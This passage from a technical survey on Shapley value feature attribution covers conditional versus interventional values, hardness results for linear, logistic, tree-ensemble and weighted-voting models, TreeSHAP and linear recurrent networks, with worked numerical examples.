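The sampling error stays small even when features are strongly correlated. Within one ordering, the features' contributions are uncorrelated across inputs, and their variances add up to the variance of the prediction. With $m$ orderings, the root-mean-square length of the error vector is therefore at most the prediction's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$. For 1,000 orderings, this bound is about 3% of the standard deviation, regardless of the number of features. The error can still be large relative to a single attribution if the total is divided among hundreds of features.

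The Gaussian assumption can cause larger errors, because the library uses only the mean and covariance of the data. Suppose $x_1$ is standard normal, $x_2 = x_1^2$, and the model outputs $x_2$. The two features have zero correlation, so the library assigns $x_1$ an attribution of zero, even though $x_1$ completely determines the output. At $x_1 = 2$, the output is 4, the mean output is 1, and the true conditional Shapley value of $x_1$ is 1.5.

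Exact duplicates make $\Sigma_{SS}$ impossible to invert. An older version of the SHAP source code merges features whose correlation is 1. It adds their weights, averages their values and divides the resulting attribution equally among them. This works for identical columns but not for the same quantity measured in two units. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 on temperature in Celsius and 0 on the same temperature in Fahrenheit. On a day that is 10 °C (18 °F) above average, the merged feature gets $1 \times (10 + 18)/2 = 14$, although the prediction is 10 above its mean.

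### Hardness for empirical and hidden Markov distributions

Marzouk and colleagues show that computing conditional values for linear regression takes polynomial time for independent features, but is NP-hard for empirical distributions (in which the rows of a finite data set are the only possible inputs) and #P-hard for hidden Markov models. Their summary lists linear regression together with decision trees and with tree ensembles for regression. Hardness for trees does not automatically extend to linear models, since most trees are not linear. A counting argument shows that the problem is hard even for a model that outputs one binary feature, which is both a tree and a linear model with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

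Take any graph, and create one binary feature for each vertex plus a feature $t$ that the model outputs. The input to explain is a row of ones, which is also the first row of the data. For each edge, add a row with zeros at $t$ and at the edge's two endpoints, and ones elsewhere. If $S$ is a set of known vertices, an edge's row agrees with the input only if $S$ contains neither endpoint. Let $c(S)$ be the number of such edges. Then $1 + c(S)$ rows remain, only one of which has $t = 1$, so

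$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + c(S)}.$$

Revealing $t$ raises $v$ to 1. For three vertices in a line, without $t$, $v$ is 1/3 when nothing is known, 1/2 when only an end vertex is known, and 1 for every other set of vertices. The Shapley value of $t$ is therefore 1/4.

The sets with $c(S) = 0$ are the vertex covers, which touch every edge, and counting them is #P-hard. We can recover their number from the attributions by changing the data in two ways. Repeating every edge row $r$ times turns $c(S)$ into $r\,c(S)$, and adding features that are 1 in the input and 0 in every edge row changes the weights of the coalitions. Enough variations of both kinds give a system of linear equations whose solution is the number of vertex covers of each size. Computing the conditional values of this model is therefore #P-hard for empirical distributions, which implies the NP-hardness that Marzouk and colleagues list.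 A hidden Markov model can reproduce any data set by using one hidden state per row, so the argument also covers hidden Markov models.

In data sets of continuous measurements, usually no two rows share an exact value, so once one feature is known, the only matching row is the input itself. Then $v(S) = f(x)$ for every non-empty $S$, and every feature gets the same attribution whatever its weight in the model. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* includes a method that avoids this by giving more weight to training rows whose known features are close to the input's.

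Both hardness results concern features with discrete values, so they don't settle the case of a general Gaussian covariance. The algorithm that takes $n^3 2^n$ steps may not be the fastest, and some covariances allow a faster one. If the features form independent blocks, each block is a separate game, and the running time is exponential only in the size of the largest block. If all features are standardised and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the expected value of a missing feature is $\rho/(1 + (s-1)\rho)$ times the sum of the $s$ known values. The calculation then takes polynomial time, because it depends only on the number of known features and the sum of their values.

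### Markov chains

Exact Shapley values can also be computed without exponential time when the features form a Markov chain, in which each value depends on earlier values only through the one just before it. The estimate of a missing feature then depends only on the nearest known feature on either side. For example, if yesterday's and tomorrow's temperatures are known, last week's adds nothing to the estimate for today.

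Suppose feature $i$ joins a coalition whose nearest known features are at positions $a < i < b$. Let $G(a,b)$ be the sum of $w_j\,\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid x_a, x_b]$ over the features between them. The new feature splits this gap in two and changes nothing outside it, so its contribution is

$$w_ix_i + G(a,i) + G(i,b) - G(a,b).$$

In a random order, $i$ meets exactly this gap if $a$ and $b$ come before it and all the other features between them come after it. With $L = b - a$, the probability is

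$$\frac{2}{(L-1)\,L\,(L+1)}.$$

If only one side has a known feature and the gap contains $m$ features, including $i$, the probability is $1/(m(m+1))$. If nothing is known yet, it is $1/n$. The Shapley value is the sum of each contribution multiplied by its probability, and this sum has at most $(n+1)^2/4$ terms. For 20 features, there are at most 110 gaps per feature, compared with 524,288 coalitions.

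For example, suppose three standardised Gaussian features have correlation 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the first and third. If the model outputs $x_1$ and the input is (1, 1, 1), the attributions are 17/24, 5/24 and 2/24. The third feature gets credit only in orderings where it comes first, because knowing either of the others makes it redundant.

Marzouk and colleagues cite an earlier polynomial-time result for weighted automata with Markovian inputs. The shortcut fails for hidden Markov models because no feature reveals the hidden state exactly, so distant features remain informative.

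### Credit for unused features

Researchers disagree about whether these values are worth computing. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the conditional definition is a mistake. In its example, a model outputs a fair bit $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which is an exact copy. The conditional value of $x_2$ is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never zero, while the interventional value is always zero. The dummy axiom does not prevent this because it applies to the game, not the model, and $x_2$ contributes to the conditional game by revealing $x_1$.

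Their argument for interventional values is causal, but it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one without changing the others, even if the real characteristics always change together. The expected output after such a change is the interventional value function.

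Conditional values also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. If a feature has $k$ exact copies, whichever one comes first in an ordering gets all the credit, so the original gets $1/(k+1)$ of it on average over all orderings. Chen and colleagues observed a milder form of this in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but including it in the explanation gave it credit and reduced the credit of the other features.

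They consider this useful for detecting bias. If a lender removes a sensitive feature from its model but keeps close proxies, the sensitive feature's interventional value is zero by construction, while its conditional value can be large. They acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis can also find the proxies.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* addresses the dilution of credit by summing the attributions within each cluster of dependent features. In the example with copies, the cluster's total does not depend on the number of copies.

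### Impossible inputs

The main objection to interventional Shapley values is that they combine the known features of one case with values from another case for the missing features. This can produce an input that never occurs, such as a very small house with ten rooms. A nonlinear model may behave erratically on such an input because it has no similar training data. A linear model uses the same coefficients everywhere, but the data may not determine them. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every real case, and both have mean zero. Then the following models make the same prediction in all of these cases.

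| Model | Interventional values at (1, 1) | Conditional values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $100x_1 - 98x_2$ | 100, −98 | 1, 1 |

Conditional values are the same for all of these models because they depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur. Interventional values differ because they also depend on outputs for inputs that never occur. When features are nearly identical, a small change in the training data can move the fitted weights from one row of the table towards another, which also changes the interventional attributions.

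Whether this is a defect depends on the question. A scientist who wants to know how the two measurements relate to an outcome has no reason to prefer coefficients of 100 and −98 to coefficients of 1 and 1. But someone who can edit one entry in a form needs to know that raising $x_1$ by 0.01 changes the third model's output by 1.

### Experiments on both sides

Much of the experimental evidence in this dispute is circular. Janzing and colleagues used linear models with three and ten Gaussian features, some with zero weight. In 1,000 further runs, they drew four features at random from 561 smartphone sensor features and predicted one from the other three. Interventional values had smaller errors, but they measured error against $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the interventional value itself.

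*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* makes the reverse comparison, treating conditional values as correct. For a linear model with three Gaussian features, Kernel SHAP, which assumes independence, did worse than every proposed alternative once the correlation exceeded 0.05. In a test with ten features, the best alternative reduced the mean absolute error from 1.182 to 0.199, but that test used boosted trees fitted to a step function rather than a linear model. These results show that the new methods approximate conditional values well, which is useful only when conditional values are the goal.

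The choice can reverse an explanation in practice. The same paper explains a boosted-tree model of mortgage default with 28 features in 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the paper's method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP.

Chen and colleagues compared how useful the two definitions were for particular tasks. In their loan experiment, interventional values were better at finding changes that lower a model's predicted risk, as the linear formula guarantees. Their gene experiment tested the attributions against a known answer outside the model. Using real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, they chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' measurements plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by average attribution size. Conditional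 values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did.

The lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest, so a causal gene can get a weight of zero. Conditional values still credit that gene, but they also credit correlated genes that have no effect. An elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated features, achieved similar accuracy with interventional values. It took seconds, while estimating the conditional matrix from 1,000 samples took six hours. For linear models, changing the regression may therefore be a faster way to share credit than changing the attribution.

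### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues concluded that interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", phrases the SHAP documentation has adopted. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance. It also states that the two coincide only when the features are independent, which is too strict for linear models. In a linear model, they coincide whenever knowing some features doesn't change the means of the others. For instance, suppose the distribution of $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2$ is $x_1$ multiplied by a random sign, with both signs equally likely. Each feature then reveals the other's magnitude but leaves its expected value at zero.

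Other papers still favour the conditional definition. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out both objections and mainly uses conditional values, on the grounds that they measure how much a model relies on the information in a feature. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) repeats the objection to unrealistic inputs and adds that interventional values can exaggerate the importance of correlated features, as they do for $100x_1 - 98x_2$. It notes that most work on conditional values produces estimates without measuring their uncertainty, and develops confidence intervals for a conditional measure of importance across a whole data set.

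Such intervals are especially useful for conditional values because conditional values depend on many more estimated quantities than interventional values do. For a linear model with 1,000 genes, interventional values require 1,000 means. Gaussian conditional values also require 500,500 variances and covariances, usually estimated from far fewer patients.

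## Logistic regression and voting ensembles

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It computes a linear score and converts it to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

In logistic regression, the score is the log-odds of the outcome, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the outcome's probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so the one-line formula gives their Shapley values. The formula fails for the probability because the logistic function is nonlinear, which makes each feature's effect on $p$ depend on the other features.

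### Log-odds and probability

Suppose two features each have weight 2, the bias is 0, and we explain the input (1, 1) relative to the baseline (0, 0). The probability is 0.500 with neither feature known, 0.881 with one and 0.982 with both.

| Position of $x_1$ | Contribution to log-odds | Contribution to probability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.381 |
| Second | 2 | 0.101 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 0.241 |

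The logistic function flattens near 1, so whichever feature is added second raises the probability less. Attributions in probability also depend on the bias. With a bias of 4, the probability would start at 0.982 and each feature would get only 0.009, while its attribution in log-odds would still be 2. An attribution of 2 in log-odds always multiplies the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, but the resulting change in probability can be large or negligible.

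Baseline Shapley values have the same signs and the same ranking in log-odds as in probability. If $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ is larger than $w_j(x_j - r_j)$, then adding $i$ to a coalition raises the score more than adding $j$ does, and the logistic function preserves that order. Interventional values can differ even in sign between the two scales. Suppose a model's score is a single feature that equals −3 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 10 a quarter of the time. The mean score is 1, so a score of 0 gets an attribution of −1 in log-odds. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the mean probability is 0.40, so the same input gets an attribution of +0.10 in probability.

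Rescaling the log-odds attributions to add up to the change in probability does not give the Shapley values either. With weights of 1 and 3 in the first example, rescaling gives 0.120 and 0.361, while the Shapley values are 0.130 and 0.352.

### Equivalence with the expected prediction

With many features of different weights, nearly every coalition can have a different score, so a fast exact method would have to avoid listing them all. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for independent features with finitely many values, computing a model's Shapley values takes polynomial time if and only if the simpler task of computing its expected prediction does.

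One direction follows from efficiency, since subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from $f(x)$ leaves $\mathbb{E}[f]$.

For the other direction, suppose we can compute the model's expected output for any independent distribution of the features. Choose a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and let every feature except $i$ keep its value from $x$ with probability $t$ and otherwise take a random value from the data. The features that keep their values form a random coalition. Let $D_i(t)$ be the expected output with feature $i$ fixed at $x_i$, minus the expected output with feature $i$ drawn at random. A particular coalition of size $k$ occurs with probability $t^k(1-t)^{n-1-k}$, so

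$$D_i(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} t^k (1-t)^{n-1-k} M_k,$$

where $M_k$ is the sum of feature $i$'s marginal contributions to all coalitions of size $k$. Computing $D_i(t)$ for $n$ different values of $t$ gives $n$ linear equations for the $n$ unknowns $M_k$. The Shapley value then follows from its definition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\, M_k$$

In the first example, $D_1(0) = 0.381$ and $D_1(\tfrac12) = 0.241$. The equation at $t = 0$ gives $M_0 = 0.381$, and the equation at $t = \tfrac12$ then gives $M_1 = 2 \times 0.241 - 0.381 = 0.101$. These are the two contributions in the table. In general, the method needs $2n$ expected outputs per feature and does not have to enumerate coalitions.

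Linear regression is tractable because its expected prediction is its output at the feature means. Van den Broeck and colleagues also list decision trees, sums of trees and factorization machines (linear models with pairwise interaction terms) as tractable. They classify logistic regression, neural networks with logistic units and naive Bayes classifiers as #P-hard.

The equivalence depends on the features being independent. When inputs are drawn from the rows of a finite data set, one pass over the data gives any model's expected prediction, but computing conditional Shapley values is #P-hard, by the earlier vertex-cover argument.

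### Counting partitions with a logistic regression

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the expected prediction of a logistic regression is #P-hard by reducing another #P-hard problem to it, that of counting number partitions. Given whole numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ with total $2c$, this problem is to count the subsets that add up to $c$.

The model takes $n$ independent fair bits, which select a subset, and computes

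$$f(x) = \sigma\Bigl(m\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i k_i x_i - c - \tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr).$$

If $m$ is large, the output is close to 1 when the subset's sum exceeds $c$ and close to 0 otherwise. Now pair each subset with its complement. If the two sums differ, exactly one of them exceeds $c$, so the pair's outputs add up to about 1. If both sums equal $c$, the outputs add up to about 0. With $P$ balanced subsets, the expected prediction is therefore about $(2^n - P)/2^{n+1}$, which gives

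$$P \approx 2^n - 2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}[f].$$

For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the balanced subsets are {3} and {1, 2}. With $m = 10$, the expected prediction is 0.3758, and the formula gives $8 - 16 \times 0.3758 = 1.99$, which rounds to 2. A scale $m$ of only about $1.4(n+4)$ makes the approximation errors too small to affect the count, so the model is easy to write down.

This proof requires a very precise expected prediction because it multiplies that value by $2^{n+1}$. For 30 numbers, an error of one in a billion would shift the count by about 2. Someone explaining a credit decision needs only two or three digits, and averaging predictions over a sample of inputs gives the expected prediction to that precision.

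The same calculation makes conditional values hard to compute for a linear model under a naive Bayes distribution, where all other features are independent given a class feature. Suppose the model outputs the class, which is 0 or 1. If the class is missing, its expected value is the probability that it is 1 given the known features. By Bayes' rule, this probability is a logistic function of a sum with one term per known feature. The linear model's value function is then a logistic regression over coalitions, and Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

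### Other attribution indices

In *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) studied indices that average a feature's marginal contributions to coalitions using weights other than Shapley's, again for independent features. If the weight depends only on the size of the coalition, $2n$ expected predictions are enough to compute the index, by the same argument as for Shapley values.

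The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. This is the same as including each other feature with probability 1/2, so the Banzhaf value of feature $i$ is $D_i(\tfrac12)$, which can be computed from two expected predictions. The Shapley value is the average of $D_i(t)$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1, because a random ordering of the features can be generated by giving each one an independent, uniformly random arrival time between 0 and 1. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$.

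The Banzhaf value requires a factor of $n$ less computation than the Shapley value, but it is still intractable for logistic regression. Barceló and colleagues prove that if an index's weights depend only on coalition size and it gives any weight to the empty coalition, computing it is at least as hard as computing the expected prediction. The Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency, so subtracting the sum of the attributions from the prediction no longer recovers $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The proof instead recovers it by computing the indices for $n$ different mixtures of the data with the input and solving a system of linear equations.

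Some indices that ignore the empty coalition are easy to compute. One uses only the coalition of all other features, so it compares $f(x)$ with the average output when feature $i$ alone takes random values. This requires one run of the model for each possible value of the feature. But in the first logistic example it gives each feature 0.101, for a sum of only 0.202, while the total change is 0.482. It also gives both inputs of the OR function zero at (1, 1), as masking one feature at a time does. Barceló and colleagues leave open which indices are easier to compute than the expected prediction.

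Interaction indices measure the joint effect of a set of $m$ features. Computing one requires $(n-m+1)(m+1)$ expected predictions if the weights depend only on set sizes. The version that includes each feature outside the set independently with a fixed probability requires $2^m$, regardless of how many features the model has.

### Weighted majority games

A classifier often reports a decision instead of a probability. If it approves every applicant whose linear score reaches a threshold, its baseline Shapley values are those of a weighted majority game, a standard model of voting. Player $i$ has $w_i$ votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota $q$:

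$$v(S) = 1 \text{ if } \sum_{i \in S} w_i \ge q, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In any order of arrival, exactly one player turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A player's Shapley value, called the Shapley–Shubik index in this setting, is the proportion of orders in which that player does so. The indices for players with 3, 2 and 2 votes are as follows.

| Quota | 3 votes | 2 votes | 2 votes |
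|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 6 or 7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 or 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

With a quota of 4, any two players can win together, so the extra vote has no effect. With a quota of 5, every winning coalition needs the player with three votes. A small change in the threshold can therefore change the attributions considerably, even though the linear score stays the same.

A player whose vote never changes the outcome is a dummy. With votes of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 12, the last player is a dummy because its vote matters only when the other votes in a coalition total 11, and those votes are all even. A single coalition that needs player $i$ to win proves that $i$ is not a dummy, but finding one may require a long search. Marzouk and colleagues cite a proof by Freixas and colleagues that testing for dummies is coNP-complete. A player's index is zero exactly when the player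 is a dummy, so for a linear classifier with a threshold, even deciding whether an attribution is zero is hard.

Marzouk and colleagues use this result to show that baseline values are hard for networks with logistic units. Their construction has only one such unit, so it is a logistic regression. They replace the threshold with a steep logistic curve whose value is at least $1 - \varepsilon$ for winning coalitions and at most $\varepsilon$ for losing ones. A dummy then has a Shapley value of at most $\varepsilon$, while any other player should have a larger one.

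The proof sets $\varepsilon = 1/(C+1)$, where $C = n\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor}$ and $1/C$ is the smallest weight of any coalition in the Shapley formula. This $\varepsilon$ is slightly too large. For example, two players with one vote each and a quota of 1 both matter, but the construction gives each a Shapley value of 5/18, below its cutoff of 1/3. The proof assumes that the curve rises by $1 - \varepsilon$ between a losing and a winning coalition, but it rises by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(C+3)$ makes the curve a little steeper and repairs the proof.

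The hard cases again involve tiny quantities. With 20 players, a player who changes the outcome of only one coalition can have an index of about 1 in 1.8 million. Randomly sampling player orders would probably miss this player, but an attribution that small would rarely matter to a reader of the explanation.

### Small integer weights

If the votes are small whole numbers, many coalitions have the same total, and we can count them without listing them. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes an algorithm by Matsui and Matsui that counts the coalitions of each size and total weight. Let $N(k, s)$ be the number of coalitions with $k$ members and $s$ votes. When a player with $w$ votes joins the table, the counts change to

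$$N_{\text{new}}(k, s) = N(k, s) + N(k-1, s-w),$$

because a coalition either lacks the new player or contains it. After adding everyone except $i$, the index of $i$ is a sum over the losing coalitions that $i$ can bring up to the quota:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!} \sum_{s=q-w_i}^{q-1} N(k, s)$$

With a quota of 5, the player with 3 votes changes the outcome when it joins a coalition that has 2 to 4 votes. Two coalitions of size one have 2 votes each and one coalition of size two has 4, so the player's index is $2 \times \tfrac16 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

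The table has about $nq$ entries. With 100 players and a quota of 50,000, that is 5 million, compared with $2^{100}$ coalitions. If the weights have 30 digits, the table is far too large to store. Complexity theorists call such algorithms pseudopolynomial because their running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) reduces the time further by treating the counts as coefficients of the polynomial $\prod_i (1 + y x^{w_i})$. Its algorithm takes on the order of $n + \min(n, q)\, q \log q$ steps to compute the indices of all $n$ players.

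The method extends to any function of an integer score, because such a function is a sum of steps. If coalition scores run from 0 to $W$, then

$$g(s) = g(0) + \sum_{q=1}^{W} \bigl[g(q) - g(q-1)\bigr]\,\mathbf{1}[s \ge q].$$

Each step is a weighted majority game, so by additivity the Shapley values of $g$ are sums of Shapley–Shubik indices, each multiplied by the height of its step. If $g(s) = s$, every step has height 1, and the indices in the table above add up over the seven quotas to 3, 2 and 2, which are the linear attributions. *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games* (2025) uses the same relation for games in which creditors divide an estate too small to pay them all. Raising the estate from $E - 1$ to $E$ changes each creditor's Shapley value by their Shapley–Shubik index at quota $E$.

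This also gives a practical method for logistic regression. If a model has 20 features, rounding each $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ to the nearest 0.001 changes the log-odds of any coalition by at most 0.01. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the probabilities change by at most 0.0025 and the baseline Shapley values by at most 0.005. If the contributions to the log-odds have a total magnitude of 20, the table has about 20,000 possible scores for each coalition size. Computing exact baseline Shapley values for the probability is intractable in the worst case, but an approximation with a guaranteed error bound takes little compute.

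### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and outputs the value stored at the leaf the input reaches. Features can interact because later tests depend on earlier results, but trees are still tractable when the features are independent. Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the expected prediction is the sum, over all leaves, of the leaf's value times the probability of reaching it.

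Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, use the same idea to compute the Shapley values directly. They split the tree into one rule per leaf, which outputs the leaf's value if the input meets all the conditions on the path and 0 otherwise. The tree is the sum of its rules, so its Shapley values are sums too. Their example predicts the chance of rain:

- Leaf A: temperature above 19 and cloudy, 0.7.
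- Leaf B: temperature above 19, not cloudy and wind above 8, 0.6.
- Leaf C: temperature above 19, not cloudy and wind at most 8, 0.4.
- Leaf D: temperature at most 19, 0.5.

Suppose each split divides the training cases in half. On a cloudless day with a temperature of 20 and a wind speed of 6, the prediction is 0.4, while the average is 0.55.

| Rule | Temperature | Cloud | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
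| A | 0.0875 | −0.2625 | 0 |
| B | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | −0.1750 |
| C | 0.1167 | 0.1167 | 0.1167 |
| D | −0.2500 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole tree | 0.0042 | −0.0958 | −0.0583 |

Each row is simple because a rule's value is a product. Revealing feature $j$ multiplies the value by a factor $q_j$, which is 0 if the feature fails its condition and, in this example, 2 if it meets it, because the condition had a probability of 1/2. If $R$ is the rule's value before any features are revealed, then $v(S) = R\prod_{j \in S} q_j$, and the contribution of $i$ to $S$ is $(q_i - 1)\,v(S)$.

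To add up these contributions by coalition size, Yu and colleagues multiply out the polynomial $R\prod_{j \neq i}(q_j + y)$, whose coefficients are the sums of $v(S)$ over coalitions of the same size. For the wind in rule B, $R = 0.6/8 = 0.075$ and the polynomial is

$$0.075\,(2+y)^2 = 0.3 + 0.3y + 0.075y^2.$$

Dividing each coefficient by the number of coalitions of the corresponding size (1, 2 and 1) and averaging gives $(0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075)/3 = 0.175$. Multiplying by $q_i - 1 = -1$ gives the −0.175 in the table.

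Nearby leaves share most of their path, so the algorithm merges their polynomials instead of treating each rule separately. It also stores each polynomial as its values at fixed points, which makes multiplication and division fast. For a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, it takes on the order of $LD$ steps per input, while the original TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, takes on the order of $LD^2$ steps.

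### The value function in TreeSHAP

When a feature is missing, the original TreeSHAP and Linear TreeShap follow both branches at any split on it and weight them by the proportion of training cases that went each way. Lundberg and colleagues presented this as an exact calculation of conditional expectations, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give a counterexample. In a data set of six rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur twice each and (0, 1) and (1, 0) once each. If only $x_2 = 0$ is known, $x_1$ is 0 with probability 2/3. A tree that splits on $x_1$ first gives both branches weight 1/2, because the weights at that split don't take $x_2$ into account.

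These weights do not give interventional values either. If only $x_1$ is known, the same tree weights the branches for $x_2$ by its distribution given $x_1$, which is the conditional rule. The attributions therefore depend on the order of the splits. For the function $x_1$ AND $x_2$ on these six rows, both the interventional and the conditional values at (1, 1) are 1/3 for each feature. The original TreeSHAP gives 5/12 to the feature the tree splits on first and 1/4 to the other, even though the function and the data are symmetric in the two features.

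Exact baseline and interventional values are also easy to compute for trees. For a given leaf, let $a$ be the number of features that meet the leaf's conditions only with their values from the input, and $b$ the number that meet them only with their values from the reference. A coalition reaches the leaf if it contains all of the $a$ features and none of the $b$ features. If some feature fails with both values, no coalition reaches the leaf. Otherwise, a leaf with value $V$ contributes

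$$V\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \quad\text{and}\quad -V\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

to each feature of the two kinds. Adding these over all leaves gives the baseline values, and averaging over background rows gives the interventional ones, whether or not the features are independent. For their polynomial-time result on hidden Markov models, Marzouk and colleagues first convert the tree to a weighted automaton, though one can also write it as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays.

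### Sums of trees and majority votes

Most tree models used in practice combine many trees. A regression ensemble adds or averages their outputs, so we can compute the Shapley values of each tree separately and combine them in the same way. The computation time grows in proportion to the number of trees.

A classifier that takes a majority vote applies a threshold to the sum of the votes, so additivity no longer helps. Marzouk and colleagues prove, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that computing its baseline values is NP-hard. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all $m$ clauses in a list, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$".

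The reduction adds a feature, $x_{n+1}$, to the $n$ variables and builds $2m - 1$ trees. Each of the $m$ clauses has a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and $x_{n+1} = 1$. Each of these trees needs at most four questions. The other $m - 1$ trees always output 0. A majority requires $m$ votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause is true and $x_{n+1} = 1$.

When the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, each coalition of the first $n$ features corresponds to the assignment that makes its members true and the other variables false. Adding $x_{n+1}$ to a coalition changes the output from 0 to 1 if the assignment satisfies all the clauses, and changes nothing otherwise. The Shapley value of $x_{n+1}$ is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution.

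A smaller formula with two clauses, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$", shows the difference between voting and averaging. It needs three trees, including one that always outputs 0.

| Ensemble | Output at (1, 1, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Average of the trees | 1/3 | −1/18 | −1/18 | 4/9 |

Each of the two solutions makes exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ true and corresponds to a coalition with weight 1/6, so the Shapley value of $x_3$ under majority voting is 1/3. We can compute the second row from the Shapley values of each tree alone, without considering the clauses jointly.

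Computing the attributions is hard only when the number of trees can grow. A few trees can be merged into one that applies all of their tests in turn, so three trees with 30 leaves each become a single tree with at most 27,000 leaves. Merging a hundred trees this way is infeasible. Marzouk and colleagues note that averaging the trees' outputs, known as soft voting, avoids the hardness, provided the explanation is for the average and not for the class predicted from it.

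Boosted classifiers often pass a sum of trees through the logistic function. Their log-odds are then as easy to explain as the output of a regression ensemble, but their probabilities are at least as hard to explain as those of a logistic regression, because a linear score over binary features can be written as a sum of single-split trees.

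## Recurrent networks that add up their inputs

A recurrent neural network stores its state as a vector of numbers and updates it after each item of the sequence. Most such networks end each update with a nonlinear function such as tanh. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, call a recurrent layer linear if it omits that function. With input $x_t$ at step $t$, a state $h_t$ of $d$ numbers and a sequence of $n$ steps, a first-order linear recurrent network computes

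$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y = c^\top h_n.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same at every step and does not depend on the inputs. The network is therefore a linear regression on the whole sequence, so the one-line formula gives its Shapley values.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the first states are $h_1 = Bx_1$, $h_2 = ABx_1 + Bx_2$ and $h_3 = A^2Bx_1 + ABx_2 + Bx_3$. After $n$ steps, the output is

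$$y = \sum_{t=1}^{n} c^\top A^{n-t} B\, x_t.$$

Each input passes through $B$ once and through $A$ once for every later step, and no two inputs multiply each other. The weight on step $t$ is $c^\top A^{n-t}B$, so if $\mu_t$ is the mean input at that step, the interventional Shapley value is

$$\phi_t = c^\top A^{n-t} B\,(x_t - \mu_t).$$

For baseline values, the reference input $r_t$ replaces $\mu_t$. A bias in the update adds the same constant to every coalition's value, so it cancels. The formula attributes the score $y$, not a decision made by applying a threshold to it.

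For example, let $A = 0.5$ and $B = c = 1$, with inputs (4, 2, 1) and zero means. The states are 4, 4 and 3, so the output is 3.

| Step | Input | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each input is twice as large as the next one, but the network halves it one more time.

These values assume that a missing step takes its mean value and keeps its place in the sequence. If we delete the step instead, all earlier inputs move closer to the end. Without its last step, the example would output 4 instead of 3. If we delete missing steps, the Shapley values are 7/3, 5/6 and −1/6, so the last input gets a negative attribution although its weight and value are both positive. The marginal contributions now depend on the coalition, because adding a step also moves the earlier known inputs further from the end. The calculation still takes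 polynomial time, because the output is a sum with one term per known input, and each term depends only on that input and the number of known steps after it. We can therefore compute the Shapley values of each term separately and add them up.

### Classical forecasting models

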